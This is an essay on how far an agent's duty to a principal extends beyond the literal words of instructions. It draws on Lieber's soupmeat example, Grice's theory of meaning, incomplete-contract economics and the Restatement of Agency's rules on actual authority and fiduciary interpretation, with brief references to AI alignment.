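# Recoverable intent and the limits of an agent's duty to a principal

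## What is a principal's recoverable intent?

Servants, lawyers, brokers, soldiers and employees act on other people's instructions. Lawyers and economists call the person who gives the instructions the principal and the person who carries them out the agent. Instructions never cover everything, so the agent has to infer what the principal wants from a few words and their context. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about how far the agent has a duty to act on that inference.

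A much-used example comes from *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (second edition, 1839), a treatise on reading legal and political texts by the Prussian-born American jurist Francis Lieber. A housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber observed that the servant cannot carry out even this order without interpreting it, however quickly he does so. He has to infer eight things that the housekeeper did not state. He should go at once, or when he has finished his other work, or the next day at the usual hour if the order comes in the evening. The money is to pay for the meat and is not a present. "Soupmeat" means the cuts that this household normally puts in soup. He should get the best he can at a fair price, and buy it from the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, not from somewhere needlessly far off. He should hand back the change. He should bring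 the meat home without adding anything nasty or harmful to it, and it is for the family, not for him.

Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, reports that the most widely read twentieth-century texts for teaching statutory interpretation reproduce the example. He argues that the order seems straightforward because the housekeeper and servant share the same assumptions and those assumptions hold up during the errand, but either condition can fail.

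The legal definition of agency is fairly narrow. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control. The definition on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) includes the agent's power to change the principal's legal position, for instance by signing a contract that binds her. Control is an important part of the legal test. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) recounts how the US Supreme Court refused in 2013 to treat the sponsors of a California ballot measure as agents of the state's people, because the sponsors answered to nobody and decided for themselves what to argue.

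Economists use a broader definition, in which one party delegates work and another performs it. Kathleen Eisenhardt put it this way in 1989, and the reference entry *Agency Theory* adopts her wording. The problem of unstated wishes arises across this wider class, so the terms here can be broad too. A principal is any person or body on whose behalf and under whose direction another acts, an agent is the one who acts, and an instruction is any direction from principal to agent about what to do or how to do it. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt (1997), whose examples in *From the Bottom Up* range from nannies to basketball players, adds that the agent must be able to understand, at least partly, what the instruction is for. He excludes a very small child who knows that he must never cross the road but has no idea why.

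### Five things an agent might follow

A servant who wants to do right by the housekeeper could start with her wording. "Soupmeat" covers anything a butcher would sell under that name, and the order sets no deadline, so he could come home a week later with the toughest cut in town and still have complied literally.

She meant the usual cut from the usual butcher, in time for the soup. The difference between wording and meaning is clearest when the speaker makes a mistake. Greenawalt imagines a written instruction to shop at 3:00 a.m. Unless the household keeps odd hours, the reader will understand that the writer meant 3:00 p.m. and go in the afternoon, and Greenawalt considers that faithful to the instruction.

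The housekeeper may also have wanted something she did not convey. Suppose she is sick of shin and has hoped for weeks that somebody would bring oxtail, but has told no one. She still did not mean oxtail when she said "soupmeat", and she could hardly complain about the shin. Greenawalt insists on the difference between wanting and instructing. A servant who knows what his employer wants has not yet been instructed to do it, and an instruction changes his responsibilities. Even if servants do owe something to unexpressed wishes, Greenawalt thinks a particular act weighs more heavily once an instruction calls for it.

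Suppose instead that the butcher is out of beef but has some good mutton. The housekeeper has no wish about mutton, because she never thought of it. If the servant could run home and ask, she would form one. Her hypothetical intent is what she would have wanted had she considered the case, and it is easy to confuse with a wish she kept to herself. Greenawalt illustrates the difference with a basketball example. A coach whose team leads by three points with twenty-four seconds left says "Don't shoot", and a player then finds herself unguarded under the basket. Had someone asked beforehand about very easy shots, the coach might have replied that she meant no shots at all, or that of course a sure basket was fine. Either way she would be reporting an intention she already had. She might also have said that she hadn't been thinking of easy shots and would now have to decide, in which case she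 had no intention about them until she was asked.

Last, the servant might aim at what is good for the housekeeper. Her doctor has told her to give up beef broth and she has ignored him. A servant who returns with lentils may improve her health, but he has overruled her. DeMott distinguishes agents from some other fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act loyally for another's benefit). A trustee can be a substitute charged with the beneficiary's best interests, whereas an agent is an extension of the principal, who keeps the power to issue new instructions and whose wishes the agent has to keep in view.

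In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives a closely similar, though not identical, list of things an AI system might align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, so the term names a kind of evidence as much as a thing to be loyal to. Gabriel points out that this evidence can be weak, because many different sets of goals would explain the same conduct, and an observer can learn little from everyday choices about what someone would want in an emergency. Informed preferences are what a person would want if rational and well informed, which is a stronger test than asking her. The housekeeper whom the servant catches at the door answers with the beliefs she actually has, mistakes included, and the more of those mistakes the servant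 corrects on her behalf, the closer he gets to buying lentils. Moral values limit what an agent may do for anybody, which is a separate matter from finding out what this principal wants.

### Beyond the words, and no further than the evidence

Recoverable intent is what a competent agent could infer the principal wants from the instruction, the context, past dealings and reasonable inquiry. It is a way of sorting the five candidates by the evidence for each, not a sixth candidate. The servant can recover the usual cut because he has bought it many times. He cannot recover the oxtail unless the housekeeper has seemed tired of shin at meals. He can be fairly sure about the mutton if he knows that the household has eaten mutton broth before and that company is coming at six. The doctor's advice is not her intent, though it might be evidence of it if she generally did what doctors told her.

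The thesis built on this notion is that an agent's duty to the principal goes beyond what the principal's words require, but does not include what cannot be inferred from the evidence.

Lieber's example of a housekeeper sending a servant to buy something is nearly enough to show that an agent's duty extends beyond the wording of an instruction. If the duty stopped at the wording, the servant could keep the change, and the housekeeper could not prevent this by giving longer instructions.

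The second half is more open to dispute, because a principal can be disappointed even when the agent could not have known better. Three of Greenawalt's points support it. An actual recipient of instructions can only do his best with the information he has and whatever more he can get quickly and with reasonable effort. A subordinate need not follow every unexpressed wish of a superior. And the person who gives an order has the basic responsibility for stating it correctly. This last point seems right in the oxtail case, where the servant could not have settled the matter by any amount of effort but the housekeeper could have done so with one word.

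Greenawalt's examples of servants interpreting orders suggest that "competent" in the definition means meeting a minimum standard of skill, applied to the evidence within that agent's reach. He notices two ways in which a reasonable listener might understand an order better than the servant who receives it. The servant may be new and ignorant of past dealings, or he may be "none too bright". The new servant lacks the evidence, so at most he should have asked, but the dull one falls short because he has the evidence and misses what it shows. Greenawalt also thinks an unusually perceptive servant should act on what he sees, even if a reasonable listener would miss it.

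Greenawalt would not accept recoverable intent as a complete account of good service. He argues that no single criterion is enough, whether it is the speaker's intent, a reasonable person's reading of the order or the agent's own best judgment, and he allows that several different acts may all count as faithful. The thesis is compatible with much of this, since it sets the limit of what the agent owes and leaves open which act within that limit is best.

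"Recoverable intent" is a label for an idea that several fields describe under other names, with overlapping but different meanings. In agency law, an agent has actual authority to act when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. Greenawalt uses "faithful performance" to mean performance that respects the speaker's authority and the agent's own role. Contract scholars write about implied terms, and AI researchers write about closing the gap between instruction and intention.

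### What is missing when an instruction runs out

Three kinds of ignorance can keep an agent from doing the right thing. First, the agent may not know the principal's wishes. For example, the housekeeper may have a firm view about shin that the new servant has not heard. In this case an answer exists, and he can find it by asking her or the cook, or by remembering what came back uneaten.

Sometimes the agent knows something the principal does not. The servant at the market can see that the usual butcher's meat looks grey this morning, or that the stall opposite has halved its price, but the housekeeper cannot. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, rested much of his case against central economic planning on knowledge of this sort. He argued that nearly everyone knows something about the particular circumstances of time and place that others do not, and that this knowledge is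 useful only if the person who has it makes the decision or takes an active part in it. Asking the housekeeper what she wants does little good unless the servant first tells her what he has seen, and the cheap meat may be gone by the time he does.

In the remaining case, neither of them foresaw the situation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart describes this case in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who make rules in advance have two handicaps, relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim, and the first leads to the second. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. Its makers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and decided that quiet was worth excluding them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The rule-makers never weighed peace in the park against that child's pleasure, so they haven't yet decided this case.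 They have to decide it now, and doing so makes their aim more definite than it was.

A principal who never considered the case has to make up her mind when asked, rather than report a view she already holds. If the agent cannot ask her, there is no view to recover, and the agent must extrapolate from what she is known to care about. As Klass explains in *Interpretation and Construction 1*, Lieber called this "construction", meaning drawing conclusions in the spirit of a text where its wording does not settle the question, notably in cases its authors did not foresee. Lieber used "interpretation" for finding the sense an author intended.

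### Why the gaps remain

Careful drafting does not close every gap. Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), defines a complete contract as one that provides for everything that can ever happen. It remarks that actual contracts are poorly worded, ambiguous and leave out important things, so economists call them incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons economists and lawyers have given for this, to apply them to machines. People cannot think of every circumstance, and those they can think of may not be worth writing down. Courts cannot verify some facts, or can do so only at great expense. Other gaps are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate, or one of them may keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal something he knows. Even a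 contract that looks complete may not be. In the paper's example, a seller agrees to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but the parties did not mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas arrived rotten.

Most of this carries over to instructions, which are drafted more hastily. Their ambiguity can also be deliberate, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes in discussing how an agent's authority is often open to interpretation. Lieber had already listed motives for such ambiguity, including wanting to leave the hearer a choice of means and to keep one's own options open.

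Adding more words doesn't solve this problem, and past some point it makes it worse. If the housekeeper had stated all eight of her unstated points, Lieber wrote, each would have needed further specifications, and "Where would be the end?" He recalled the nursery stories in which a pedant, trying to be absolutely clear, explains his explanations until he dies of hunger. The editor of a later edition added a real case. In June 1838 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Victoria* on the Thames and killed a fireman named Andrew Brown. The coroner's jury returned a finding that repeatedly used "then and there" and put the scalding water and steam at ten gallons and the burning coals at half a bushel. The Court of Queen's Bench still held the finding fatally defective because it didn't state when the explosion happened or, since "instantly" might mean the next day, when Brown died.

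If gaps are permanent, somebody has to decide what happens in them. Oliver Hart and Sanford Grossman asked who has the right to decide about the missing things. In Hart's illustration, a power plant opens beside a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it and charge a high price for anything better. The plant can protect itself by buying the mine beforehand, because it can then order the manager to dig low-ash coal.

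The independent mine owner in this story exploits a gap in the contract, as the theory predicts, but an agent in the legal sense is not allowed to. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit, as the law's general answer to the fact that a principal cannot make every desire explicit. If the power plant sent a purchasing agent to buy "pure" coal, the agent would have to consider why the plant wanted it pure.

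## How can an order mean more or less than its words?

A purchasing agent who asks why the plant wants its coal "pure" is deliberately working out what the speaker means, which listeners do in every conversation without noticing. The standard account of how they do it comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who first asked what it is for a person to mean something, and later how a person can mean something that her sentence does not.

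### Meaning as an open intention

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, concluded that when a person tells us something, he intends us to believe it partly because we recognise that intention. He reached this definition by trying simpler ones and finding cases that broke them. Intending to make somebody believe something is not enough, since a man who drops B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, hoping the detective will suspect B, has not told the detective anything. Being open about the intention is not enough either. When Herod presents Salome with the head of St John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. Grice thought that Herod was letting her know, not telling her, because the head would have convinced her whatever she made of his intentions. Similarly, a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X will alarm Mr X even if he comes across it by accident, but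 a drawing of the same scene will alarm him only if he thinks the artist is informing him and not just doodling.

Orders fit the same pattern. Grice imagines wanting a greedy visitor to leave the room. If he throws a pound note out of the window, the visitor will go after it, but Grice hasn't meant anything by throwing it. If he points to the door, he is counting on the visitor to see what he wants and to leave partly for that reason. Likewise, a policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but he means something only when he waves.

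As Neale (1992) explains in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, Grice later decided that the immediate effect an order aims at is an intention in the hearer, with the action to follow. For a principal and an agent, the account then comes to this. She means by her words that he should do something if she says them intending

1. that he form the intention to do it,
2. that he recognise that she intends (1), and
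3. that this recognition be part of his reason for (1).

Neale doubts Grice's verdict on Herod and would replace the last condition with a requirement that the speaker not try to deceive the hearer about the other two. This deals with some deceptive cases, such as one where a man lets rats loose in a house to put off a buyer, knowing that the buyer is watching and thinks he is unseen.

The definition leaves out most of a speaker's further aims. If she wants one effect to lead to another, what she meant includes only the effect that depends on the hearer recognizing her intention. The housekeeper may be sending for soupmeat because she hopes to outdo her sister-in-law at dinner, but she did not mean that by "fetch some soupmeat", even if the servant knows about this hope and chooses the meat accordingly.

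### Working out what an order implies

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, separates what a speaker says from what she implies. What she says is close to the conventional meaning of her words, once the hearer knows whom and what she is talking about and which sense of an ambiguous phrase she means. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the remark about prison, the speaker says only that the friend hasn't been there yet, but she implies something less flattering, perhaps that he is the sort to give in to temptation.

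Hearers can work out what a speaker means from the words because they assume that people who talk to each other are cooperating. Grice's Cooperative Principle asks each speaker to contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. Under it he lists maxims that speakers should give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, avoid saying what they believe false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. He wrote these as if conversation were only for exchanging information, but admitted that this was too narrow and that the scheme had to cover directing other people's actions as well. His analogies come from joint work. For example, a man mending a car who needs four screws expects his helper to hand him four, not two or six.

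Suppose the housekeeper says, "Fetch some soupmeat, and count the change." If the servant buys the meat, counts the change, finds it sixpence short and walks home, he has done what she said without doing what she meant. He could have worked out her meaning by following Grice's pattern of reasoning. He has no reason to think she spoke without a purpose, but counting coins is no use in itself. Her remark would be pointless unless she thinks the butcher may cheat them and wants the servant to put it right in the shop. She knows he can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him thinking it, so he can conclude that this is what she wants him to understand.

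Grice allowed that hearers may grasp an implication at once, without working through these steps, but there must be an argument that could replace the intuition. The argument draws on the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and both parties must have all of these and know that they both do. A servant who has never heard of the butcher's reputation can therefore follow the maxims faultlessly and still miss the implication.

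The housekeeper could also have cancelled the implication by adding, "but don't argue if it's short, I only want to know." Or she could leave it vague. Grice noticed that when several explanations can each make sense of a remark, the speaker has implied only that one or another of them holds. The housekeeper may suspect the butcher, think the servant is careless with coins, or need the exact money for the milkman. If nothing in the context favours one of these, the servant cannot work out a more precise order, however clever they are.

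### Humpty Dumpty's problem

Grice held that a speaker implies something only if, among other conditions, the speaker thinks the hearer can work it out. Without some such condition, a theory that bases meaning on intention seems to let people mean anything by anything. Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument", and insists that his words mean whatever he chooses.

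In 1968 the philosopher Alfred MacKay accused Keith Donnellan of agreeing with Humpty Dumpty. Donnellan had argued that a speaker can refer to someone with a description that does not fit him, as when a party guest asks who the man drinking a martini is and the man's glass contains water. According to Woodfield's *On Referring Referentially*, MacKay allowed that such a remark may tell the audience whom the speaker is talking about, but refused to call it reference. Donnellan replied the same year that intending is not like wishing, because what a person can intend depends on what he expects, and Humpty Dumpty had no reason to expect Alice to understand him. Donnellan added that he could end his own reply with "There's glory for you" and mean a nice knock-down argument, because by then his readers would know how to take it. Teaching material from The Open University defends Grice similarly,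 arguing that Humpty Dumpty talks about choosing and wanting, neither of which amounts to intending.

Philosophers have stated the constraint in stronger and weaker forms, several of which appear in *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions* (Devitt, 2020). For Stephen Schiffer, a speaker who refers to a woman as "she" must expect the hearer to recognise which woman he means. Reinaldo Elugardo and Robert Stainton required only that the speaker have reasonable expectations about what the hearer can figure out. In 1992 Neale held that a speaker cannot mean to produce an effect if he thinks there is little or no hope of producing it. By 2004 he had weakened this to the claim that one cannot intend what one believes to be impossible.

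On any of these versions, a housekeeper who knows that the servant cannot guess she wants oxtail cannot mean oxtail by "soupmeat". This is one argument for treating recoverability as a limit on the agent's duty. If the agent's job is to do what the principal meant, and she can mean only what she thinks he can recognise, then the job does not include wishes she knows he cannot recognise.

The argument is weaker than it looks because the constraint concerns what the speaker expects, and she may be wrong. A housekeeper who forgets that her servant started yesterday can expect him to know the usual cut. She then means the usual cut and satisfies every version of the constraint, though he has no way of discovering it. Elugardo and Stainton's wording comes closest to helping because it requires the expectation to be reasonable, but even a reasonable expectation can be wrong.

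Devitt thinks that the constraint is false in all its forms. He imagines a shipwrecked woman whose only hope is to swim to shore. Even if she believes that she won't make it, or that she can't, she can rationally intend to reach the shore, because her life is at stake and she might be mistaken. Donnellan had himself pointed out that desperate people will try things that are very unlikely to work. Devitt would replace the constraint with the psychological generalisation that the less likely a person thinks she is to succeed, the less likely she is to form the intention. On this view, Humpty Dumpty could have meant "a knock-down argument" by "glory", but anyone who knew what the word means in English would be unlikely to try.

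Speakers sometimes want to be misunderstood, too. In *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, Sneaky Reference*, Michaelson objects that the Gricean view rules out referring to something while expecting to be misunderstood, which he thinks people can do. For example, a manager might tell a clerk to send a file to John, privately meaning the John in accounts, and know that the clerk will send it to the other John and take the blame.

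A principal would be in the same position as Devitt's swimmer if he shouted an order through the door of a burning room, almost certain that nobody outside could make it out. If Devitt is right, he would mean what he shouted. Yet nobody would say that the people outside failed him by not obeying, and nobody would blame the clerk for picking the wrong John. In both cases the principal meant something that the agent had no duty to do. So the limit on the agent's duty holds even if the constraint on meaning is false, and it must rest on something else, such as Greenawalt's point that the person who gives an order is responsible for stating it properly.

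An agent can also owe more than an order means. When the housekeeper sent the servant for meat, she did not mean that he should tell her if the chimney was on fire, but he still has a duty to. Such duties come from the relationship. Frickey (1995), in *Faithful Interpretation*, observes that a trusted employee who looks after children for a long period has in effect a general responsibility to act suitably as things come up. He thinks that such an employee may therefore have much more freedom than a judge applying a statute, and that the difference does not come from language, or necessarily from what the person giving the instructions intended.

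### Six readings of "Don't shoot"

Greenawalt instead starts by asking what a person who receives an order should do, and then asks which notion of meaning would fit. In his main example, the coach has said "Don't shoot" and a player named Cheryl is unguarded. For simplicity, he first assumes that the coach had a definite view about very easy shots and that Cheryl cares only about following it. The meaning of "Don't shoot" could then lie in its literal language, in how people generally use such words, in the coach's intent, in what a reasonable listener would understand, or in what the most perceptive listener would understand. The order might also have no meaning that settles whether she should shoot.

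People often give unqualified orders without wanting unqualified obedience, which is a problem for reading the coach's "Don't shoot" literally, as forbidding shots of any kind. A parent who sends a child to his room for fifteen minutes does not want him to stay there if a bear comes in through the window, and it would be odd to insist that the order means he should. One could follow the literal meaning only where it is not obviously unsuitable, but Greenawalt replies that there is then no principled way to say how unsuitable it must be before it is set aside. Even finding the literal meaning takes some knowledge of basketball. A team that is behind will often foul its opponents on purpose, which gives them free throws, and no coach who says "Don't shoot" wants her players to refuse them.

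General use handles the bear better, since nobody uses "stay in your room" to cover bears. But any description of how coaches use "Don't shoot" can be made more exact. A coach of beginners probably wants no shots at all, whereas professionals rarely miss easy shots and can judge which ones are easy. The score matters too. When the team leads by five, two more points put the game almost out of reach, but when it leads by one, its opponents might gladly give up two points for a chance to score three. Greenawalt sees no reason why an inquiry that considers the players' skill and the state of the game shouldn't also consider this particular coach and team, but it would then no longer be an inquiry into general use.

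If the order means what the coach intended, its meaning fits well with Cheryl's task. Some writers object that meaning cannot depend on a mental state that nobody may ever discover, and they appeal to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks against a private language. Frickey illustrates the worry with a sentence discussed by the legal scholar Paul Campos, "the red fish swims at dawn". It could be an angler's advice about catching red snapper or a spy's report that a submarine leaves at sunrise, and for Campos it means whichever the speaker intended. Greenawalt does not think the objection works in the coach's case. She had one of two intelligible views, both of which fit her words moderately well, and which one she had is a fact like any other about the past, even if there is little evidence for it. He is more bothered that the true meaning could differ from the best assessment anyone could have made.

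That concern leads to the two readings based on the listener's understanding. What a reasonable listener would understand is a convenient standard, but some listeners are more perceptive. Cheryl, like the unusually perceptive servant, should use her better insight, and it would be confusing to say that doing so goes against the order's meaning. So Greenawalt prefers the best assessment that a player could make. He limits it to evidence available to the players, which excludes what only the coach's husband knows, and he counts evidence that arrives up to the moment of choice. An order's meaning can therefore change as evidence comes in, for example if the coach explains herself at the next time-out.

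But a perceptive player should sometimes follow an order as others understand it, even when she knows the coach meant something else. Suppose a new coach shouts the number of a play, and only Cheryl, who has played for her before, realises that the coach has confused it with the number of a better one. There are no time-outs left, and the others will run the play they heard, so Cheryl should run it too. When people have to act together at once, the meaning most of them understand matters more than the intent only one of them recognises. Someone who reviews an action afterwards also tends to ask how an ordinary listener would have understood the order.

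The last possibility, that the meaning doesn't settle the matter, doesn't help Cheryl. Greenawalt would accept it if the considerations on both sides were hopelessly indecisive, but if they lean either way, he would be very reluctant to say the order has no bearing on what she should do.

Even a player who has settled on one of these readings does not yet know what to do. When the probabilities are close, it may be safer to act on the less likely reading. Greenawalt also assumes, to simplify the analysis, that Cheryl cares only about the coach's wishes, and he denies that this is usually the right attitude for a subordinate. He tentatively concludes that it may be best not to look for a single sense of "meaning". His examples show that no single kind of meaning covers everything an agent needs to know, but they do not require that conclusion. Greenawalt acknowledges that one could keep a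 single account of meaning, such as the speaker's intent, and treat everything else as a separate question about what the agent should do. That division seems clearer, because it lets one say that Cheryl knew what the coach meant and was right to run the other play.

### The best guess as the meaning

Some philosophers of literature have turned a view close to Greenawalt's best assessment into a definition of meaning. Jerrold Levinson's hypothetical intentionalism, which he set out in the 1990s, holds that a literary work means what a suitably informed reader would have the best reason to think its author intended. The reader may use the text, the author's other works and publicly known facts about the author's life and times, but not private evidence such as a diary entry that explains a poem. The well-supported hypothesis gives the meaning even if the author intended something else.

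Levinson and Donnellan both deny that Humpty Dumpty can make words mean whatever he likes, but for different reasons. On Levinson's view, Humpty Dumpty's private intention doesn't affect the meaning if no reader could reasonably attribute it to him. Others think the author's intention wholly determines the meaning. Puolakka reports that one of them, William Irwin, accepts that "there's glory for you" meant a nice knock-down argument if Humpty Dumpty intended it to.

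Critics of Levinson, including Noël Carroll and Robert Stecker, have asked why anyone would prefer a well-supported hypothesis about an intention to the intention itself. People form hypotheses to find out what is true. If a reader learns from a reliable letter that the author meant something else, it seems perverse to keep defending the earlier guess as the best one available from public sources. The critics also find the line between public and private evidence arbitrary. Levinson answers that literature has its own conventions, and that an author who publishes a poem offers it to readers who are entitled to judge it by what is publicly available. He grants that in ordinary conversation we want to know what the speaker meant.

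This concession matters more for agents than the dispute about poems does. An order is practical conversation, and Frickey says it is hard to regard a reader as an author's agent in any meaningful sense. Suppose a servant overhears the housekeeper tell her sister that by "soupmeat" she always means shin. The servant has learned something private, and should use it.

Like Levinson's view, recoverable intent ties the standard to the evidence, but it does not treat the best guess about what someone meant as the meaning. The housekeeper, for example, forgot that her servant was new. On a theory like Levinson's, her order meant whatever he could most reasonably take it to mean, so if that was brisket and he brings brisket, nothing has gone wrong. It is more natural to say that she meant shin and that he misunderstood her through no fault of his own. She will then tell him she meant shin, and he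 will buy it next week.

### The game with dice

All this assumes that the principal had some intention about the case. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a man telling him, "Shew the children a game." Wittgenstein teaches them to gamble with dice, and the man says he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have thought of ruling out dice games when he gave the order.

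The man probably did not have to think of the unsuitable games to exclude them, and Greenawalt's parent was not thinking about bears either. The man's protest is proper, and he would be lying or confused if he claimed to have run through a list of such games beforehand. Later in the book, Wittgenstein says that a person can correctly claim to have meant a rule to apply in a certain way to a case he had not thought of, since meaning it is not the same as thinking of it. Grice agreed at least that intentions need not be conscious events. He said he did not wish to fill our talking life with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and he thought explicitly formulated intentions to mean something were fairly rare.

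So an intention can exclude dicing even if dicing never came to mind. But a principal does not necessarily have an intention about every case on which she would have an opinion if asked. The man who wanted the children shown a game presumably already thought that young children should not gamble. Had the teacher asked, he would have said "of course not" without weighing anything. His intention was settled, but his words were too broad for it. A coach who never considered very easy shots may be in a different position. She wants to keep the ball away from the other team, but she would also like two more points. Those aims conflict when a player is under the basket, and she has not yet decided between them.

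What she says afterwards is poor evidence of which position she was in. Greenawalt notes that a coach who never thought about easy shots may well shout "I told you not to shoot!" once a player has missed one. She may even believe she is reporting what she had in mind. Grice observed that in a few very difficult cases, a speaker's answer about what he meant is "more like a decision" and is not based on memory. His example was a philosopher who has to explain an obscure passage in his own book.

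Earlier conduct is a better guide. If the man had once taken a pack of cards away from the children because they were playing for pennies, a teacher who knew this could tell that the order excluded gambling with dice. Likewise, the coach may have made clear in past games that "Don't shoot" always allows a shot nobody could miss. Greenawalt says Cheryl would then be carrying out the instruction by shooting. But if the coach has never made up her mind about such shots, a player who knew everything she was thinking when she gave the order would still not find an answer there.

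## What does the law expect an agent to infer?

Cheryl answers only to her coach, but an agent who buys and sells for a principal commits the principal to deals with strangers. If the principal later objects to a deal, a court has to decide whether the agent had authority to make it, which usually depends on what he should have understood from the principal's instructions. English and American judges have long decided such cases, many of them about cargoes and horses, and the American Law Institute has condensed the American decisions into a few short rules.

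### The rule in the Restatement

Under section 2.01 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an agent's reasonable belief about what the principal wishes gives him actual authority only if he holds it when he acts and it accords with her "manifestations" to him. A manifestation can be anything she says, writes or does that conveys her wishes. The agent must hold the belief himself, so a servant who is sure the housekeeper wants shin but buys oxtail to annoy her has no authority to buy it, even if a brighter servant would have worked out that she wanted oxtail. The belief must also be based on her manifestations. The butcher's opinion of what she would like doesn't give the servant authority unless she has given him reason to rely on it.

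Section 2.02 covers how much an agent may infer from what his principal conveys. He may do whatever her manifestations designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives as he reasonably understands them. If he knows what she means by an expression, that meaning governs, however peculiar. If he does not, he must read her words as a reasonable person in his position would, considering the context, the circumstances he has notice of, and his fiduciary duty to her.

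This standard sorts servants much as Greenawalt did, excusing the new one but not the dull one.

Under section 8.09 of the current Restatement, the agent must stay within his actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott, 2007) classes staying within authority as a duty of performance, like competence and diligence, rather than a duty of loyalty. The agent's inference about what the principal wants therefore determines both what he may do in her name and what he is answerable to her for. The first Restatement, which Justice Bouck (1935) quoted in *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n*, already based authority on conduct of the principal that, "reasonably interpreted, causes the agent to believe" that she desires the act.

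By then English judges had worked out in some detail what counts as incidental. A horse-dealer's agent sent to sell a horse could also guarantee that it was sound, since people in that trade usually did. A private owner's servant could give that guarantee if he sold the horse at a fair or public market, but not if he sold it privately. An estate agent asked to find a purchaser could not sign a contract of sale, because estate agents normally just passed on offers. Another estate agent could sign, because his client had told him to sell and had then accepted the price.

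Trade practice explains these results better than wording does, but what it can add is limited. By a custom of the tallow trade, a broker could buy one large lot in his own name and divide it among his clients. In 1874 the House of Lords refused to apply this custom to a client who did not know of it when he ordered fifty tons, because it turned his agent into a seller whose interests were opposed to his. Judges also read formal documents more strictly than letters or conversation. In one case, a power of attorney (a document formally appointing an agent) allowed the agent to sell, assign and transfer property, but the court would not let him pledge the property as security for a loan. A merchant's note saying "do what you can with these" might well have given him wider authority.

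### Reading instructions as a fiduciary

Section 2.02 mentions fiduciary duty at the end of a list of things to consider, but DeMott, who was the Reporter (in effect, the chief drafter) for the *Restatement (Third)*, gives it much more weight. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott writes that the agent's fiduciary duty is a benchmark for interpreting the principal's instructions, and so links the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal's power of control. The principal can control the agent only if he reads her instructions with the aim of doing what she wants.

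DeMott illustrates this with a menagerie owner who tells her buying agent, "Buy no more horses." Somebody then offers him a pair of zebras. If the owner gave the order because the stables are full, it rules out zebras too. If she gave it because she was bored with horses and wanted something more exotic, he can probably buy them. Suppose the agent also earns a commission on every purchase. He then has a reason to read "horses" as excluding zebras, and a person dealing at arm's length might insist on that reading. A fiduciary has to interpret the order by what he knows of the owner's reasons, not by his interest in the commission.

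In another of DeMott's examples, the owner gives the agent $100,000 to spend on animals "as you see fit", and he buys cobras, knowing that she dislikes them. He acts wrongly even though the instruction doesn't exclude cobras and seems to leave the choice to his taste, because she gave him discretion to use on her behalf. If he had instead bought a tarantula, and she turned out to loathe spiders but had never shown it, he would have done nothing wrong.

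The agent might also spend some of the money on a giraffe from his own collection. Even if the giraffe is healthy and fairly priced, and the principal has wanted one for years, the purchase is a problem because the agent is both buyer and seller. DeMott's list of loyalty duties includes a duty not to deal with the principal as an adverse party. The principal can consent to the sale, but the agent must act in good faith and first tell her the material facts, including that he owns the giraffe.

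DeMott uses a subtler case from the Restatement, about a jockey, to explain why such side interests matter. An owner pays a jockey $500 to ride her horse Grace. A gambler who has bet heavily on Grace promises him $5,000 if she wins, and neither of them tells the owner. Grace wins, as everyone wanted, but the jockey has still breached his duty. The owner may want Grace to win today without wearing herself out for later races. With $5,000 at stake, the jockey may understand "don't push her too hard" differently than he would for his $500 fee alone. DeMott argues that only the principal can assess how best to further her own interests, and that a side payment can bias the agent's understanding of what she has asked for.

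An agent who buys the cobras or the giraffe has complied with the words of his instructions. Oliver Hart's mine owner also complied with the words of his contract when he supplied high-ash coal, and he may well have been within his rights. But the agent's literal compliance doesn't excuse him, because he used the gaps in his instructions against the person who had trusted him to fill them.

Some of this inference doesn't require a fiduciary duty. Grice's listener, who assumes that people speak for a purpose, would also work out that "as you see fit" did not extend to cobras. The duty matters more when the evidence is balanced between two readings and one pays the agent better. Ordinary interpretation permits either reading, but the duty stops him from choosing between them by what he will earn. It doesn't let him overrule the principal for her own good, as the servant with the lentils did.

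### A wish that arrives too late

Suppose the menagerie owner, whose last instruction to her agent was "Buy no more horses," changes her mind and writes to him that he may buy them again. He buys a mare while the letter is in the post. She wants him to buy horses at that point, but he has no actual authority to buy the mare, because nothing she has conveyed to him gives him reason to believe that she wants it.

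The principal can keep the mare if she likes, because the law allows her to ratify an unauthorised act, which means adopting it afterwards as if she had authorised it from the start. She can also refuse, for example if the mare turns out to be lame, and leave the agent to deal with the seller. The agent took a risk by guessing that she had changed her mind, even though he guessed correctly.

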